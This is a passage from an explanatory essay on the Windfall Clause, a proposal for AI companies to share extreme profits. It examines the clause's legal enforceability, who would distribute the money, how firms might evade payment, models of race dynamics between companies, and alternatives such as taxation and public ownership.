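Directors must act in the corporation's interests, so a shareholder could object that they have no right to promise away a trillion dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues base their answer mainly on the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Delaware allows corporations to make charitable gifts. Under the business judgment rule, courts rarely second-guess directors who are informed, have no personal interest in a decision and reasonably believe it helps the company. A gift can help by earning goodwill among customers, employees or politicians.

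A gift must also be reasonable in size, and Delaware courts treat the 10% limit on tax deductions as a helpful guide but don't apply it strictly. In 1990 a court considered a gift by Occidental Petroleum to build a museum for the art collection of its chief executive, Armand Hammer. One side valued the gift at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15% to 17%. The court approved a settlement that included the gift without deciding which figure was right.

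A windfall payment could be far larger than any of these percentages, so the legal argument depends on judging the promise by how likely the firm is to ever have to pay, as assessed when the directors make it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the promise to stock options. In 2005 Facebook, which investors had valued at about $100 million that year, gave Mark Zuckerberg options that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay for running a $100 million company, but nobody knew in 2005 that the options would be worth so much. The analogy works well for the problem of hindsight but less well for what the company receives, because options reward an executive for raising the value of everyone's shares, while a windfall payment takes money from shareholders, who can benefit only through goodwill.

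An older Windfall Clause would be safer from shareholder challenges than a new one. Shareholders normally have three years from signing to challenge such a contract, and later payments do not restart that period. Courts are also reluctant to cancel a contract when doing so would harm an innocent third party, which here would be the recipient of the money.

The recipient could probably enforce the promise too. American courts are unusually willing to enforce pledges to charities, though courts in California and New York look for evidence that the charity acted in reliance on the pledge. Setting up an organization to receive the money could count as such reliance. The contract would be stronger if the recipient promised something in return, such as publicizing the company's gifts.

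No court has ruled on a contract like this, however, and the argument is weakest for the companies most likely to earn windfall profits. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that signing might breach the directors' duties if such profits were imminent. If Anthropic argued that the profits were too remote to matter, a shareholder's lawyer could quote the company's own predictions to investors about accelerating AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI have one advantage over the ordinary corporations in the analysis, because a public benefit corporation can defend a gift by citing its stated purpose as well as goodwill.

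The analysis also barely covers companies incorporated elsewhere, such as SpaceX, which moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Chinese law requires companies to "bear social responsibilities," but nobody can enforce that provision, and O'Keefe and colleagues call their reading of Chinese law preliminary.

### Who would receive and spend the money

The other party to the contract would be a distributor, a body that receives the money and spends it or passes it on. O'Keefe and colleagues want the distributor to do as much good as possible with each dollar, resist corruption and political pressure, be accepted by the public as a fair decision-maker, and be acceptable to the firms that must sign.

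These aims conflict. A dollar usually does the most good in a very poor country, but people elsewhere may not support a scheme that gives them nothing, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest every country could receive a minimum amount. Companies might sign more readily if they had some say over the spending, but that would give them back the influence the distributor is supposed to resist.

O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three bodies that could distribute the windfall. Experts in fields such as public health, economics and psychology would run the first, the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, and would make grants to whatever projects improved human welfare most cheaply. These managers would live in different countries and could not approve grants that mainly benefited their own. Several managers would have to agree to each grant, perhaps in a secret vote. They might earn bonuses based on an auditor's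 estimate of how many years of healthy life their grants had bought per dollar.

Normally only a state attorney general can sue the managers of an American charity for misusing its money, and few attorneys general have much reason to try. The fund's charter could therefore give an outside organization the right to sue, an idea from the law professor Geoffrey Manne. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the fund should have procedures for replacing corrupt managers, but they do not work out those procedures or say who would appoint the managers in the first place. Whoever did so could shape the fund's priorities for years.

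In the second sketch, the Windfall Trust, trustees would hold the money in equal shares for every living person, or perhaps every adult, and could pay it out or invest it for future beneficiaries. With a world population of about 8.3 billion, a firm earning 5% of gross world product would provide about $123 a year for each person, and one earning 20% would provide about $1,040. A firm earning 0.5% would provide 61 cents, and sending it could easily cost more than that. Beneficiaries could take trustees to court for neglecting their interests, but O'Keefe and colleagues put off deciding how to run a trust with billions of beneficiaries. The trust might also use its money to buy the firm or some of its assets, which would return part of the windfall to shareholders.

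The third distributor, the AI for Good Fund, would use AI to pursue the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, a list of aims such as ending poverty and hunger. Specialized teams would work on fields such as health, the environment and infrastructure. An oversight body would create the teams, divide the money among them and close those that performed badly. National governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives might each hold seats on its board.

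AI firms would know better than most people what their technology could do for these teams. But they also sell the computing power and models the teams would need. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting a firm contribute these instead of cash, and deduct their value from what it owes, only if a team asks for them. Their price would still need careful checking, since a firm could pay off much of its debt by overvaluing its own products.

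None of the three bodies would control the AI. If a distributor received stock, O'Keefe and colleagues would make it non-voting, so the firm's existing voting shareholders would keep their power over the technology. There is a separate dispute about who would direct the money in practice, given management's influence over a signatory.

### Evasion and the terms that might prevent it

A firm that owed hundreds of billions of dollars a year could afford to spend heavily on avoiding payment. Most obviously, it could book the profit in another company under the same ownership. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they earned them. This would make the clause harder to avoid than taxes that depend on where a company reports its profit.

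The firm could also try to pay everything out to shareholders first. Delaware law generally lets a company pay dividends only from what remains after subtracting its debts, and a binding windfall obligation would count as a debt. A narrow exception allows dividends from recent profits, so the contract should require the firm to pay the distributor before shareholders.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that shareholders would not gain by selling the technology to a company that had not signed. Suppose a firm's AI is worth $3 trillion, of which $2 trillion would go to the distributor and $1 trillion to shareholders. An outside buyer might offer $2 trillion, twice what the shareholders now expect. But the sale price would count as profit, so the distributor would take a share of it. If that share were again two-thirds, shareholders would be left with about $670 billion, less than the $1 trillion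 they would get by keeping the AI.

That reasoning works for a sale but not for a spin-off, in which a company turns part of its business into a separate company and gives the new shares to its existing shareholders. A spin-off has no sale price to count. A firm earning 5% of gross world product would owe $1,022 billion, but if it split into five independent companies that each earned 1%, they would owe about $57 billion in total, even if all five remained bound. The same people could own all five. To prevent this, the contract would have to base payments on the combined profits of every company descended from the signatory, perhaps for decades. Such a term might penalize a breakup that regulators had ordered for good reasons.

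Courts can help with some of these tricks, because the law lets creditors reverse transfers that a debtor makes to cheat them. But a signatory that owed large sums would be among the most powerful organizations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that it might bribe or threaten officials, or overwhelm the distributor in court. They suggest choosing courts with wide reach, making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees and giving the distributor a stake in the firm. The distributor could also have a right to use any AI that would help the firm in litigation, although the firm would presumably supply it. These terms could make evasion harder, but they all require a functioning legal system, which no contract can guarantee.

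Renegotiation is harder to prevent because it is legal. The parties to a contract can normally change it whenever both agree. For years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had a term under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence. According to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), the term appeared to end in April 2026, before anyone had applied it. A distributor might similarly accept less money to get some of it sooner, particularly if its managers were close to the firm. The intended beneficiaries would not be parties to the contract, so they could stop the change only if the contract gave them, or an organization acting for them, a right to object.

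O'Keefe and colleagues do want the promise to be modifiable in one case. If a government heavily taxed the same profits, the firm could ask an independent international body to let the tax replace some or all of its obligation. They think a fair global tax should replace the clause, but a badly designed national one should not. The body would have difficulty telling the two apart, and would be under great pressure from both the firm and the government collecting the tax.

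### Why a company might sign, and why none has

O'Keefe and colleagues think a company could gain from signing even if it felt no obligation to. A credible promise to share might attract researchers who care about the public good and persuade governments not to tax or seize the company's profits later. The company would earn goodwill as soon as it signed, but it wouldn't have to pay until years later, if at all.

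Companies have offered to share their profits before to avoid confiscation. Union Minière, which mined uranium in the Belgian Congo for the first atomic bombs, made so much money that it worried about criticism and nationalization. In 1946 it offered the colonial government 100 million Belgian francs for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor declined, to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits. This is a slightly awkward precedent for the clause, because the company made its offer only after it had the money, and the people of the colony got nothing from it.

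The evidence on recruitment is thin. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid wages 38% lower than firms with a poor one. The two groups of firms could differ in many other ways. Leading AI companies in 2026 were also competing for staff with stock worth millions of dollars.

Signing might also reduce investment, because investors would expect a smaller reward for extreme success. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the chance of such success adds little to a company's present value, and that a firm earning windfall profits would still have plenty to invest. The first reply was stronger in 2020 than it is for companies whose investors now hope for that success. The second does not answer the objection, because a firm with plenty of cash will still reject a project if the clause and taxes take most of the return. A signatory might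 lose investors to rivals that had not signed, which would give every company a reason to wait for the others to sign first.

No leading AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause by late 2026. *Democratising AI* (2023) calls the proposal a "middle-ground approach" to sharing AI profits, but the companies have chosen other arrangements. The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund and the OpenAI Foundation each hold shares in their respective companies, so their wealth rises with the company's value long before its profits reach 1% of gross world product. A Windfall Clause that took effect at that threshold would have raised nothing from either company so far.

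The arrangements also differ in how firmly they bind the company. Anthropic's board can choose whether to add shares to its fund, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's warrant entitles it to more stock once the company "reaches a valuation milestone," according to an OpenAI statement quoted by TelecomTalk. Of the arrangements still in force at the leading companies, the warrant is the closest to what O'Keefe and colleagues proposed, because OpenAI fixed the condition in advance and a separate legal entity holds the right. OpenAI's earlier cap on investors' returns was closer still, because it would have sent everything above a set limit to the nonprofit, but OpenAI removed it in 2025.

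## The objection that managers would direct the money

A Windfall Clause would set how much a company must give away, but somebody would still have to choose the recipients. Larks (2023), a pseudonymous writer on the EA Forum, argues in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* that in practice the company's own management would choose. Larks thinks this would make a few executives far more powerful and could make the race to build advanced AI more dangerous.

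### How a gift to humanity becomes a manager's budget

Larks starts with an ordinary company, where a founder who is also chief executive might own 10% of the profits and a hired executive much less. Outside investors own the rest, and a board monitors how management uses it. Suppose a clause makes the company donate half of its profits. The founder's personal share falls from 10% of the profits to 5%. But if the founder also decides where the donations go, they direct 55% of the profits, and most of the donated money would otherwise have gone to investors.

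The stated purpose would do little to limit the founder's choices. In their short paper, O'Keefe and colleagues define "donate" roughly as using the money to benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to harms from the AI that earned it. That description could fit a think tank that wants either stricter or looser AI laws. Larks doubts that "all humanity" could bring a class action over a bad choice, and expects the boards of many technology companies to be too weak to object.

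Larks accepts that an executive could not spend the money on yachts. But very rich people often have strong political interests, and spending on those would probably count as philanthropic. Larks writes that for someone with such interests, controlling the account is "roughly as good as having the money personally."

Few firms would ever owe as much as half of their profits. Larks thinks a firm that reached the clause's highest bracket could cause the largest transfer and concentration of wealth in history. That is plausible for a firm earning 20% of gross world product, which would owe $8.6 trillion a year. Relative to world output, this is more than four times what the oil price rises of the 1970s cost importers each year. A firm earning 5% would owe $1.022 trillion, about half as much as the oil transfer by the same measure, though one management team would control this money, while the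 oil money went to many governments.

Misha Yagudin, commenting on the post, doubted that investors are as broad a group as Larks suggests, since fund companies vote on behalf of index-fund savers. American stock ownership is very unequal, but even the richest 1% of households number more than a million, while a management team might be a dozen people.

Larks thinks billionaires' charity does a lot of good, but objects that the clause would deliberately create more of this private power than an ordinary market would, and at the companies where power matters most.

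### Who could go to court

Larks is mostly right that humanity cannot sue, but some people can. Which people can sue depends on the legal form of whatever holds the money.

| Where the money is | Who can usually sue | What a court would examine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charity or charitable trust | The state attorney general, fellow directors or trustees, and sometimes a donor | Self-dealing, neglect, or spending on things that are not charitable |
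| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders above a threshold | Whether directors made an informed, disinterested and rational decision |
| Trust for a non-charitable purpose | People named in the trust document or appointed by a court | Whether trustees followed the stated purpose |
| Fund that the company owns | The company | Whatever the fund's own agreement requires |

A trust can be invalid if its purpose is too broad. In 1804 an English court considered a will that left money for "objects of benevolence and liberality" of the Bishop of Durham's choosing. The court refused to uphold the trust because those words covered more than charity and nobody could hold the bishop to them. A lawyer drafting a Windfall Clause today would avoid this problem by limiting the money to charitable purposes, but the trustees would still have a very wide choice of charities.

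Attorneys general do sometimes act when the stakes are high. Those of California and Delaware negotiated conditions with OpenAI before it restructured in 2025. But they mainly protect charitable assets from theft, neglect and private benefit. If a director honestly prefers funding an opera house to funding malaria nets, an attorney general has little basis to object, because both are charitable. Courts occasionally let beneficiaries sue too, such as elderly people who qualify for a particular charity's home, but they look for a small and identifiable group, and a charity meant to benefit all eight billion people doesn't have one.

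Shareholders who own at least 2% of a Delaware public benefit corporation can sue over how its directors balance profit against the public interest. If the company is listed, $2 million worth of stock is enough. Anthropic's listing therefore lowered the threshold from tens of billions of dollars to $2 million, or about 22,500 shares at the November 20 closing price. An advocacy group could buy that many and sue, so Larks is slightly too pessimistic. The group would probably lose, because Delaware law protects any informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person could approve. Most shareholders would also have more reason to sue over too much giving than over badly chosen recipients.

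Trusts for a non-charitable purpose were traditionally invalid in most cases because they had no beneficiary to enforce them, but Delaware now permits them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust. Its purpose concerns humanity, but when Anthropic set it up, the trust agreement gave the right to enforce it to the company and to groups of stockholders who had owned a large enough stake for long enough.

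### Independent trusts, boards and shareholders' choices

The commenter Raemon had assumed that the Windfall Clause would work like GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people, and agreed that letting a chief executive direct the money would be bad. Ben West replied to Larks that all the distributors in the original proposal seemed to be outside the AI company's control. If that is right, the chief executive would not control the spending.

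Larks answered that the post was about how companies would carry out the idea. Larks knew of no firm that had signed such a clause and created a binding trust for it, and expected management to have great influence over the design of any trust. The objection therefore applies to a company that designs the body distributing its money, and much less to one that has to pay a body somebody else set up.

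Influence over the first trustees can last a long time if those trustees choose their successors. According to Zinner, the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose their successors, can renew their own terms without limit, and must notify a committee of the company's board before they appoint anyone. A Windfall Clause could instead let courts, universities or several governments appoint the distributor's trustees. Those appointers would have their own interests, but they would not owe their positions to the company.

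An independent body can also lose its influence if the company finds a way around it. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board to protect the ice cream maker's social mission. The two sides later fought over politics, and Unilever eventually spun off its ice cream businesses. According to Fortune (2026), this ensured the board could never again impose costs on the parent company. A distributor with a contractual right to a share of profits would be harder to escape if the contract also covered spin-offs.

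Yagudin asked whether board oversight of the donations would help. Larks expected a board to stop the worst abuses, such as buying yachts for the chief executive, but to leave management free to choose among respectable causes. For example, the board might not object if management preferred PlayPumps, merry-go-rounds that pumped water poorly in African villages, to malaria nets. If shareholders took more interest, they might elect directors for their views on charity, and political parties might nominate candidates. Larks thought this would amount to replacing part of shareholders' dividends with a vote over a shared charitable account.

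West also suggested letting shareholders allocate the donations in proportion to their holdings. Larks agreed that this would weaken a chief executive's reason to race, but pointed out that a shareholder who already gives to charity could cancel out the clause's effect by giving less elsewhere.

From 1981 to 2003, Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, tried something like West's suggestion. It let many of its shareholders name charities to receive a fixed sum for each share they owned, and gave away about $197 million this way. Buffett ended the program after opponents of abortion, angry about some of the recipients, boycotted saleswomen at a Berkshire subsidiary. The program spread the decisions among shareholders, but the largest shareholder still directed the most money. By Zinner's figures, Google owned 13.4% of Anthropic's outstanding stock after the offering, so the same rule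 there would let Google direct a large part of the money, a role few people would choose to give a rival AI developer.

### Naming the recipients in advance

Larks's own preferred repair is to fix the recipients before anyone knows which company will win. If every firm had to pay the same recipients, winning would no longer bring control over the donations. Larks lists several candidates and admits that none is ideal:

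- All people equally, in cash. Larks insists on cash because spending money "on behalf of" everyone would bring back the problem of who decides. Paying everybody would be hard to organize.
- All Americans equally, or the US government. Either would be easier to pay, but the dividing line at the border is somewhat arbitrary.
- The United Nations, which in theory represents most people. Larks expects it to waste a lot.
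- Investors in all the companies building advanced AI. This would give the losers of the race a share of the winner's profits, but it would probably break antitrust law.
- The world's stock markets, through a fund that buys shares and never sells them. This would benefit existing shareholders most.

Larks also jokingly proposes King Charles II and "give it to me." The second joke is fair, because people who design these schemes tend to imagine that they or their friends will be in charge.

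A named recipient could also sue if the company failed to pay, which would solve much of the enforcement problem. But the choice of recipient might look foolish decades later. A company that in 2026 promised all the money to worker retraining might find by 2050 that there were few jobs to train people for. Somebody would then need the power to change the recipients, and the company's managers would want that power.

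Paying every country the same amount would avoid the choice, but Larks calls the idea absurd. If the 193 members of the United Nations split $1,022 billion equally, Tuvalu would get about $530,000 for each resident and India less than $4. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested a minimum payment per country, which could be small enough to avoid such a large gap.

### How well the arrangements of 2026 fit

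No leading company has signed a Windfall Clause, so nobody can test Larks's prediction directly. The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund fits it best. Anthropic owns the fund, and outsiders have no general right to sue over its grants. Anthropic says it chose the legal form for its "adjustability between different forms of giving," and that flexibility benefits whoever decides how the fund gives.

The board also decides whether to add shares as the company grows. 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出 株価が5割上がるごとに最大2％追加* (2026) gives the offering price as the baseline for these additions, so the first could come at $124.50 a share.

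The fund is better than Larks feared in two respects. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors, so formally, the chief executive does not have final authority. Anthropic's promise about lobbying and political donations also addresses Larks's main worry. But the fund could still pay for think tanks, university centers or journalism, which can shape political opinion without lobbying.

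Anthropic's matching of staff donations shows that a company can give money without choosing the causes itself. Larks's argument is about money that would otherwise have gone to somebody else, so it doesn't apply to the founders' pledges to give away their own shares.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was one of eight people on the OpenAI Foundation's board after the 2025 restructuring, so he cannot direct its money alone. But that board's overlap with the company's board makes it more like the friendly boards Larks describes than the independent distributors in the original proposal.

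However, Larks may have overestimated how much ordinary corporate governance constrains managers. Meta has no donation clause, yet Mark Zuckerberg's voting majority let him keep funding Reality Labs, its virtual and augmented reality division, through more than $60 billion of operating losses. Where a founder already has that much freedom, a clause that sent money to an outside distributor would reduce the money the founder controls.

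### When a leader gains from giving profits away

A small calculation shows when a company's leader would welcome a clause. Suppose the leader owns a fraction e of the company's profit P, the company donates a fraction c, and the leader values each donated dollar that they direct at v dollars of their own money. Without the clause, the leader's payoff is eP. With it, the payoff is:

e(1 − c)P + vcP

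Under the clause, the leader loses e dollars for each dollar donated and gets back v, so the leader gains whenever v is greater than e, however large the donation.

Suppose the profit is $100 billion, the leader owns 10% and the company donates half.

1. Without the clause, the leader receives $10 billion.
2. If the leader cares nothing about directing donations, v is 0 and the payoff falls to $5 billion.
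3. If directing a dollar is worth 90 cents to the leader, v is 0.9. The payoff rises to $5 billion plus $45 billion, or $50 billion.

The problem is worse when managers own a small stake, as it is with the pet projects that Jensen and Meckling's analysis covers. Each of Anthropic's seven controlling founders owns about 1.3% of the company, so a dollar the company donates costs each of them little more than a cent. An older, smaller example is the museum that Occidental Petroleum built for Armand Hammer's art collection. Hammer owned less than 1% of the company, so other shareholders paid for nearly all of the museum that bears his name.

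A leader can have a high v without being vain or power-hungry. Someone who sincerely plans to give away most of their fortune already values a charitable dollar about as much as a personal one, so the founders who have pledged 80% of their wealth may have some of the highest values of v in the industry.

This also creates a legal problem for a company whose leaders want to sign. Courts defer to directors who have no personal interest in a decision. If the leaders would direct the money, a shareholder could argue that they were buying themselves influence with other people's profits.

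### Whether sharing would slow a race or speed it up

A race is dangerous if companies skip safety work to finish first. O'Keefe and colleagues expected that a promise to share the winnings would make companies less tempted to do so, because it would narrow the gap between the rewards for first and second place. Larks thinks the winner would instead gain a "massive slush fund for political pet projects." A leader who was content to lose to IBM's diversified investors might try much harder to beat a rival with opposite politics and trillions of dollars to spend.

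An incentive to race depends on the difference between winning and losing, so the payoff calculation cannot settle this. Suppose the leader owns no part of the rival, and both companies have promised half of their profits to the same independent distributor. The leader values each dollar given to the distributor at 90 cents. Winning $100 billion in profit is then worth $50 billion to the leader, compared with $10 billion without the promises. But if the rival wins the same profit, the distributor still receives $50 billion, which the leader values at $45 billion. The promises therefore reduce the leader's gain from winning from $10 billion to $5 billion.

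If each winner directs its own donations and the leader places no value on the rival's causes, the gain from winning rises to $50 billion. If the leader dislikes those causes enough to count each dollar spent on them as a 50-cent loss, the gain rises to $75 billion.

Larks adds that losers own part of the winner through stocks in their retirement accounts, so they would receive less of its profit under a clause. This matters much less, because a rival chief executive with $10 billion spread across a $70 trillion stock market would own about 0.014% of the winner. Donating half of a $100 billion profit would cost that person about $7 million. Larks agrees that this point was not central to the argument.

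### A model of the race

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) use a mathematical model to reach the hopeful conclusion in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. They say the original proposal was mainly about fairness and that its effect on safety is a surprising extra benefit.

The starting point is a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which several firms race to build transformative AI. Each firm has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster. If a disaster happens, every firm gets nothing.

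Enmity measures how much a firm minds losing to a rival. At 0, a rival's victory is as good as its own, and at 1 it is as bad as a disaster. When the firms know each other's capabilities, the outcome is:

winner's safety = lead in capability ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If it chose a higher level, the second firm would prefer to cut its own safety and win, even though this would make a disaster more likely.

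Bova and colleagues then have the winner donate part of the prize. They assume that the winner and losers value the donations equally. Suppose the winner donates half, and every firm values a donated dollar at 80 cents.

1. Winning without a disaster was worth 1. It is now worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9.
2. Losing without a disaster was worth 0.5. It is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65.
3. Losing is therefore 72% as good as winning, instead of 50%, and the effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.28.
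4. The winner's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 28%.

Both firms gain. The winner's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.65 because it is much more likely to survive. The benefit would be smaller at the rates O'Keefe and colleagues suggested. If the winner donated 16%, as a firm earning 5% of gross world product would, the chance of disaster would fall only to 54%.

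Firms could also sign a clause before they know who is ahead. In the paper's main example, with two firms, the formulas imply an average disaster risk of about 23% without a clause. If both firms pledge the entire prize, winning is no better than losing, so neither has a reason to cut safety and the risk disappears. Each firm would agree to this if it valued a donated dollar at 58 cents or more. With five firms, the average risk without a clause is 45%, and each would agree if it valued a donated dollar at 33 cents or more. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms gain most from a clause when the race is most dangerous, though they advise policymakers not to make it more dangerous on purpose.

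Firms may each wait for the others to sign first, so the clause takes effect only if every competitor has signed. No company has to commit alone, but a single company that refuses can block the whole agreement.

Bova and colleagues also ask whether firms would want to leave the clause once they learned who was ahead. Firms would usually want to stay, because most leaders would still prefer the clause to a dangerous race. But a leader far enough ahead to be completely safe anyway would lose money by staying. The model ends when a firm wins, so it doesn't explain why the winner would hand over the money. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

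The model also makes the strict assumptions that there is one winner, that a disaster hurts all firms equally, and that no firm can earn windfall profits without risking a disaster. Most importantly for Larks's objection, the players are firms rather than the people who run them. A donated dollar is never worth more to a firm than one it keeps, and the winner gets no extra value from choosing the causes. The model therefore leaves out leaders who want control of the money.

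### Adding control to the model

The model can include Larks's leaders if it allows the winner and loser to value the donations differently. The table uses the same lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 as before, and the winner again donates half.

| Value of a donated dollar to the winner | Value to the loser | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No clause | No clause | 0.40 | 60% |
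| 80 cents | 80 cents | 0.72 | 28% |
| $1 | 50 cents | 0.40 | 60% |
| $1 | 20 cents | 0.31 | 69% |

At this level of enmity, the clause makes the race safer only if the loser values the winner's donations more than half as much as the winner does. The size of the donation affects how much the risk changes but not whether it rises or falls. Larks can therefore be right about some clauses, and Bova and colleagues about others.

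Rival leaders might nearly agree on some causes. Someone who loses the race would probably still be glad if the winner's money paid for malaria vaccines or cancer research. The loser is much more likely to see the winner's political spending as worthless or harmful. Banning political spending might therefore improve safety more than raising the donation rate, provided the ban covered all of the money and somebody outside the company could enforce it.

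*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also finds that sharing would help, using a model in which two firms decide when to release advanced AI. If the first firm takes nearly everything, each may release too early for fear that the other will. If they split the prize equally, the pressure to be first disappears. The paper suggests a Windfall Clause for this. But a clause that paid charities would give a rival nothing directly, so it would work only if the rival valued the charities' work almost as much as its own profit. An equal split between competitors would work better in the model, but it would probably run into the antitrust problem that Larks mentions.

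Firms may also slow down without any promise to donate. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximizing firms that can choose at any moment to pause, race or do something in between, while safety research advances at a steady rate. When neither firm is ahead, both pause if their AI is only slightly too capable for existing safety methods, but race if it is far too capable. Dario Amodei has called for companies to slow down in this way, but Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's registration statement to mean that the company will not do so by itself.

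## The case for taxation and public ownership

A government can tax an AI company that has never signed a Windfall Clause. Tax officials can audit the company's accounts, charge interest on late payments and seize property. Voters can also remove legislators who spend the money badly. Supporters of taxation and public ownership conclude that elected governments should decide where windfall profits go.

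Milton Friedman's complaint about corporate giving doesn't apply to legislators, because voters elect them to decide how to tax and spend. But voters have only loose control over the money, since candidates differ on dozens of issues and few places let people vote separately on a tax.

### How much control citizens would get

Proposals for sharing the gains from AI differ in what citizens would receive. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank them by how much control citizens would gain over capital, meaning the machines, buildings and companies that would earn most of the income if AI did most of the work. From least control to most, the options are:

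1. Philanthropy. The owners give away what they like.
2. Universal basic income. The government pays everyone cash. Citizens influence the companies only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate them.
3. A public wealth fund. The government owns shares, so it can also vote as a shareholder, and it receives dividends wherever the company moves.
4. Universal basic capital. Citizens own shares themselves, and they vote and collect dividends without going through the state.
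5. Universal basic capital with kill switches. Each citizen can also shut down or even destroy some piece of equipment. Trammell and Ho include this mainly to show how far the idea could go, and they acknowledge that it would be extremely risky if done badly.

The ranking is not strict. A democratic government that used a large fund's votes aggressively might give citizens more influence than they would have as millions of small shareholders. Universal basic capital could also consist of non-voting shares, like the Class N stock in Anthropic's fund.

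The main argument for control is that a cash payment lasts only as long as the state keeps paying it. After the Industrial Revolution, employers and governments needed workers who could read and lived close together in cities, which also made it easier for workers to organize strikes and demand the vote. If robots did all the work, people would have no labor to withdraw, but control of a kill switch would give them something like the power to strike.

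Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic, because rich countries already support many people whose labor employers don't value highly, such as the elderly and the disabled. The elderly are a weak example, since they vote in large numbers and most workers expect to be old themselves. Support for severely disabled people is better evidence that a society can keep paying people who have little economic power. But the taxpayers who fund it today are mostly workers with votes and bargaining power, and nobody knows whether a small class of machine owners would be as generous.

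Even if control is valuable, the government could give people cash and let them buy shares. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why it might provide the shares itself. People used to living on wages may save too little. Widespread ownership also protects everyone from a few very powerful owners, so each person who sells their shares leaves others less protected. And a large fund can invest in private companies and use its votes more easily than individuals can. But people know their own needs, and someone with debts may be better off with the cash.

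Russia's privatization shows how ownership can become concentrated when people are free to sell their stakes. In 1992 the government began giving citizens vouchers with a face value of 10,000 rubles, which they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold their vouchers cheaply or entrusted them to funds that later collapsed, and buyers with money built up large holdings. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also turn each citizen's share into something close to a basic income with voting rights.

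### Taxes that raise money when wages shrink

Rich countries raise much of their revenue from wages. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood calculate how much a wage tax could raise as AI takes over work in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). In their model, the most it can raise as a share of total output is:

w ÷ (1 + ε × w)

Here w is workers' share of income, and ε measures how much less people work when a tax lowers their pay. If ε is 0.5, a wage tax can raise at most 46% of output when workers earn 60% of income, and less than 5% when they earn 5%. American governments collect taxes equal to about 25% of output. A wage tax alone could not raise that much if workers earned less than about 29% of income. Output might grow so quickly that wage taxes still raised more dollars than today, but governments would be collecting a shrinking share of output while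 more people needed help.

Korinek and Lockwood would first tax consumption, for example through sales taxes. A rate of about 37.5% would replace all current US tax revenue. People pay a consumption tax whether they spend wages, dividends or old savings, so a permanent 25% rate has the same effect as a 20% tax on all wages plus a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth. A consumption tax also doesn't penalize saving, because money invested now and spent later faces the same rate as money spent today. A yearly tax on investment returns, however, discourages investment by making later spending more expensive.

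However, very rich people spend little of what they own. An Anthropic founder with $23 billion who spent $50 million a year would owe about $19 million a year at a rate of 37.5%, or less than 0.1% of the fortune. In theory, saving only postpones the tax, since the untaxed money keeps growing until the founder or an heir spends it. But until then the owner keeps the shares and any votes and influence that come with them. A consumption tax can therefore pay for a basic income without moving citizens any further up Trammell and Ho's ranking.

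Windfall profits are a more direct target. Economists distinguish the normal return on an investment, which is what investors need to make it worthwhile, from rent, which is anything above that. A tax on rent doesn't discourage investment, because investors would have gone ahead for less. A cash-flow tax is designed to reach only the rent. At a 30% rate, it would work like this:

1. A company spends $100 on a data center and deducts the whole cost at once. This saves it $30 in tax, so its owners have put in $70.
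2. If the data center brings in $110, the company pays $33 and the owners keep $77. They earn 10% on their $70, the same as they would have earned without the tax.
3. If it brings in $1,000, the government gets $300.
4. If it brings in nothing, the owners lose $70 and the government loses $30.

Under a 30% tax that treats gains and losses equally, the government is in effect a silent partner with a 30% stake, so such a tax is more like public ownership than it looks. It also answers part of the shareholders' argument about risk, because the government shares the losses. Korinek and Lockwood warn that this is hard in practice, since the government would have to send money to failing companies. Norway does it for oil, taxing petroleum profits at 78% and, since 2022, refunding the tax value of losses under the largest part of that tax. But this may be harder with AI companies, which may be able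 to move to a country with lower taxes, while an oil company can't move its oilfield.

Some proposals would tax AI itself. A token tax charges for each small piece of text or other data that a model produces. Korinek and Lockwood would apply it only to consumers, as part of an ordinary sales or value-added tax, and exempt businesses so the tax doesn't discourage them from using AI. They would avoid taxing chips and robots at first, because such taxes reduce investment.

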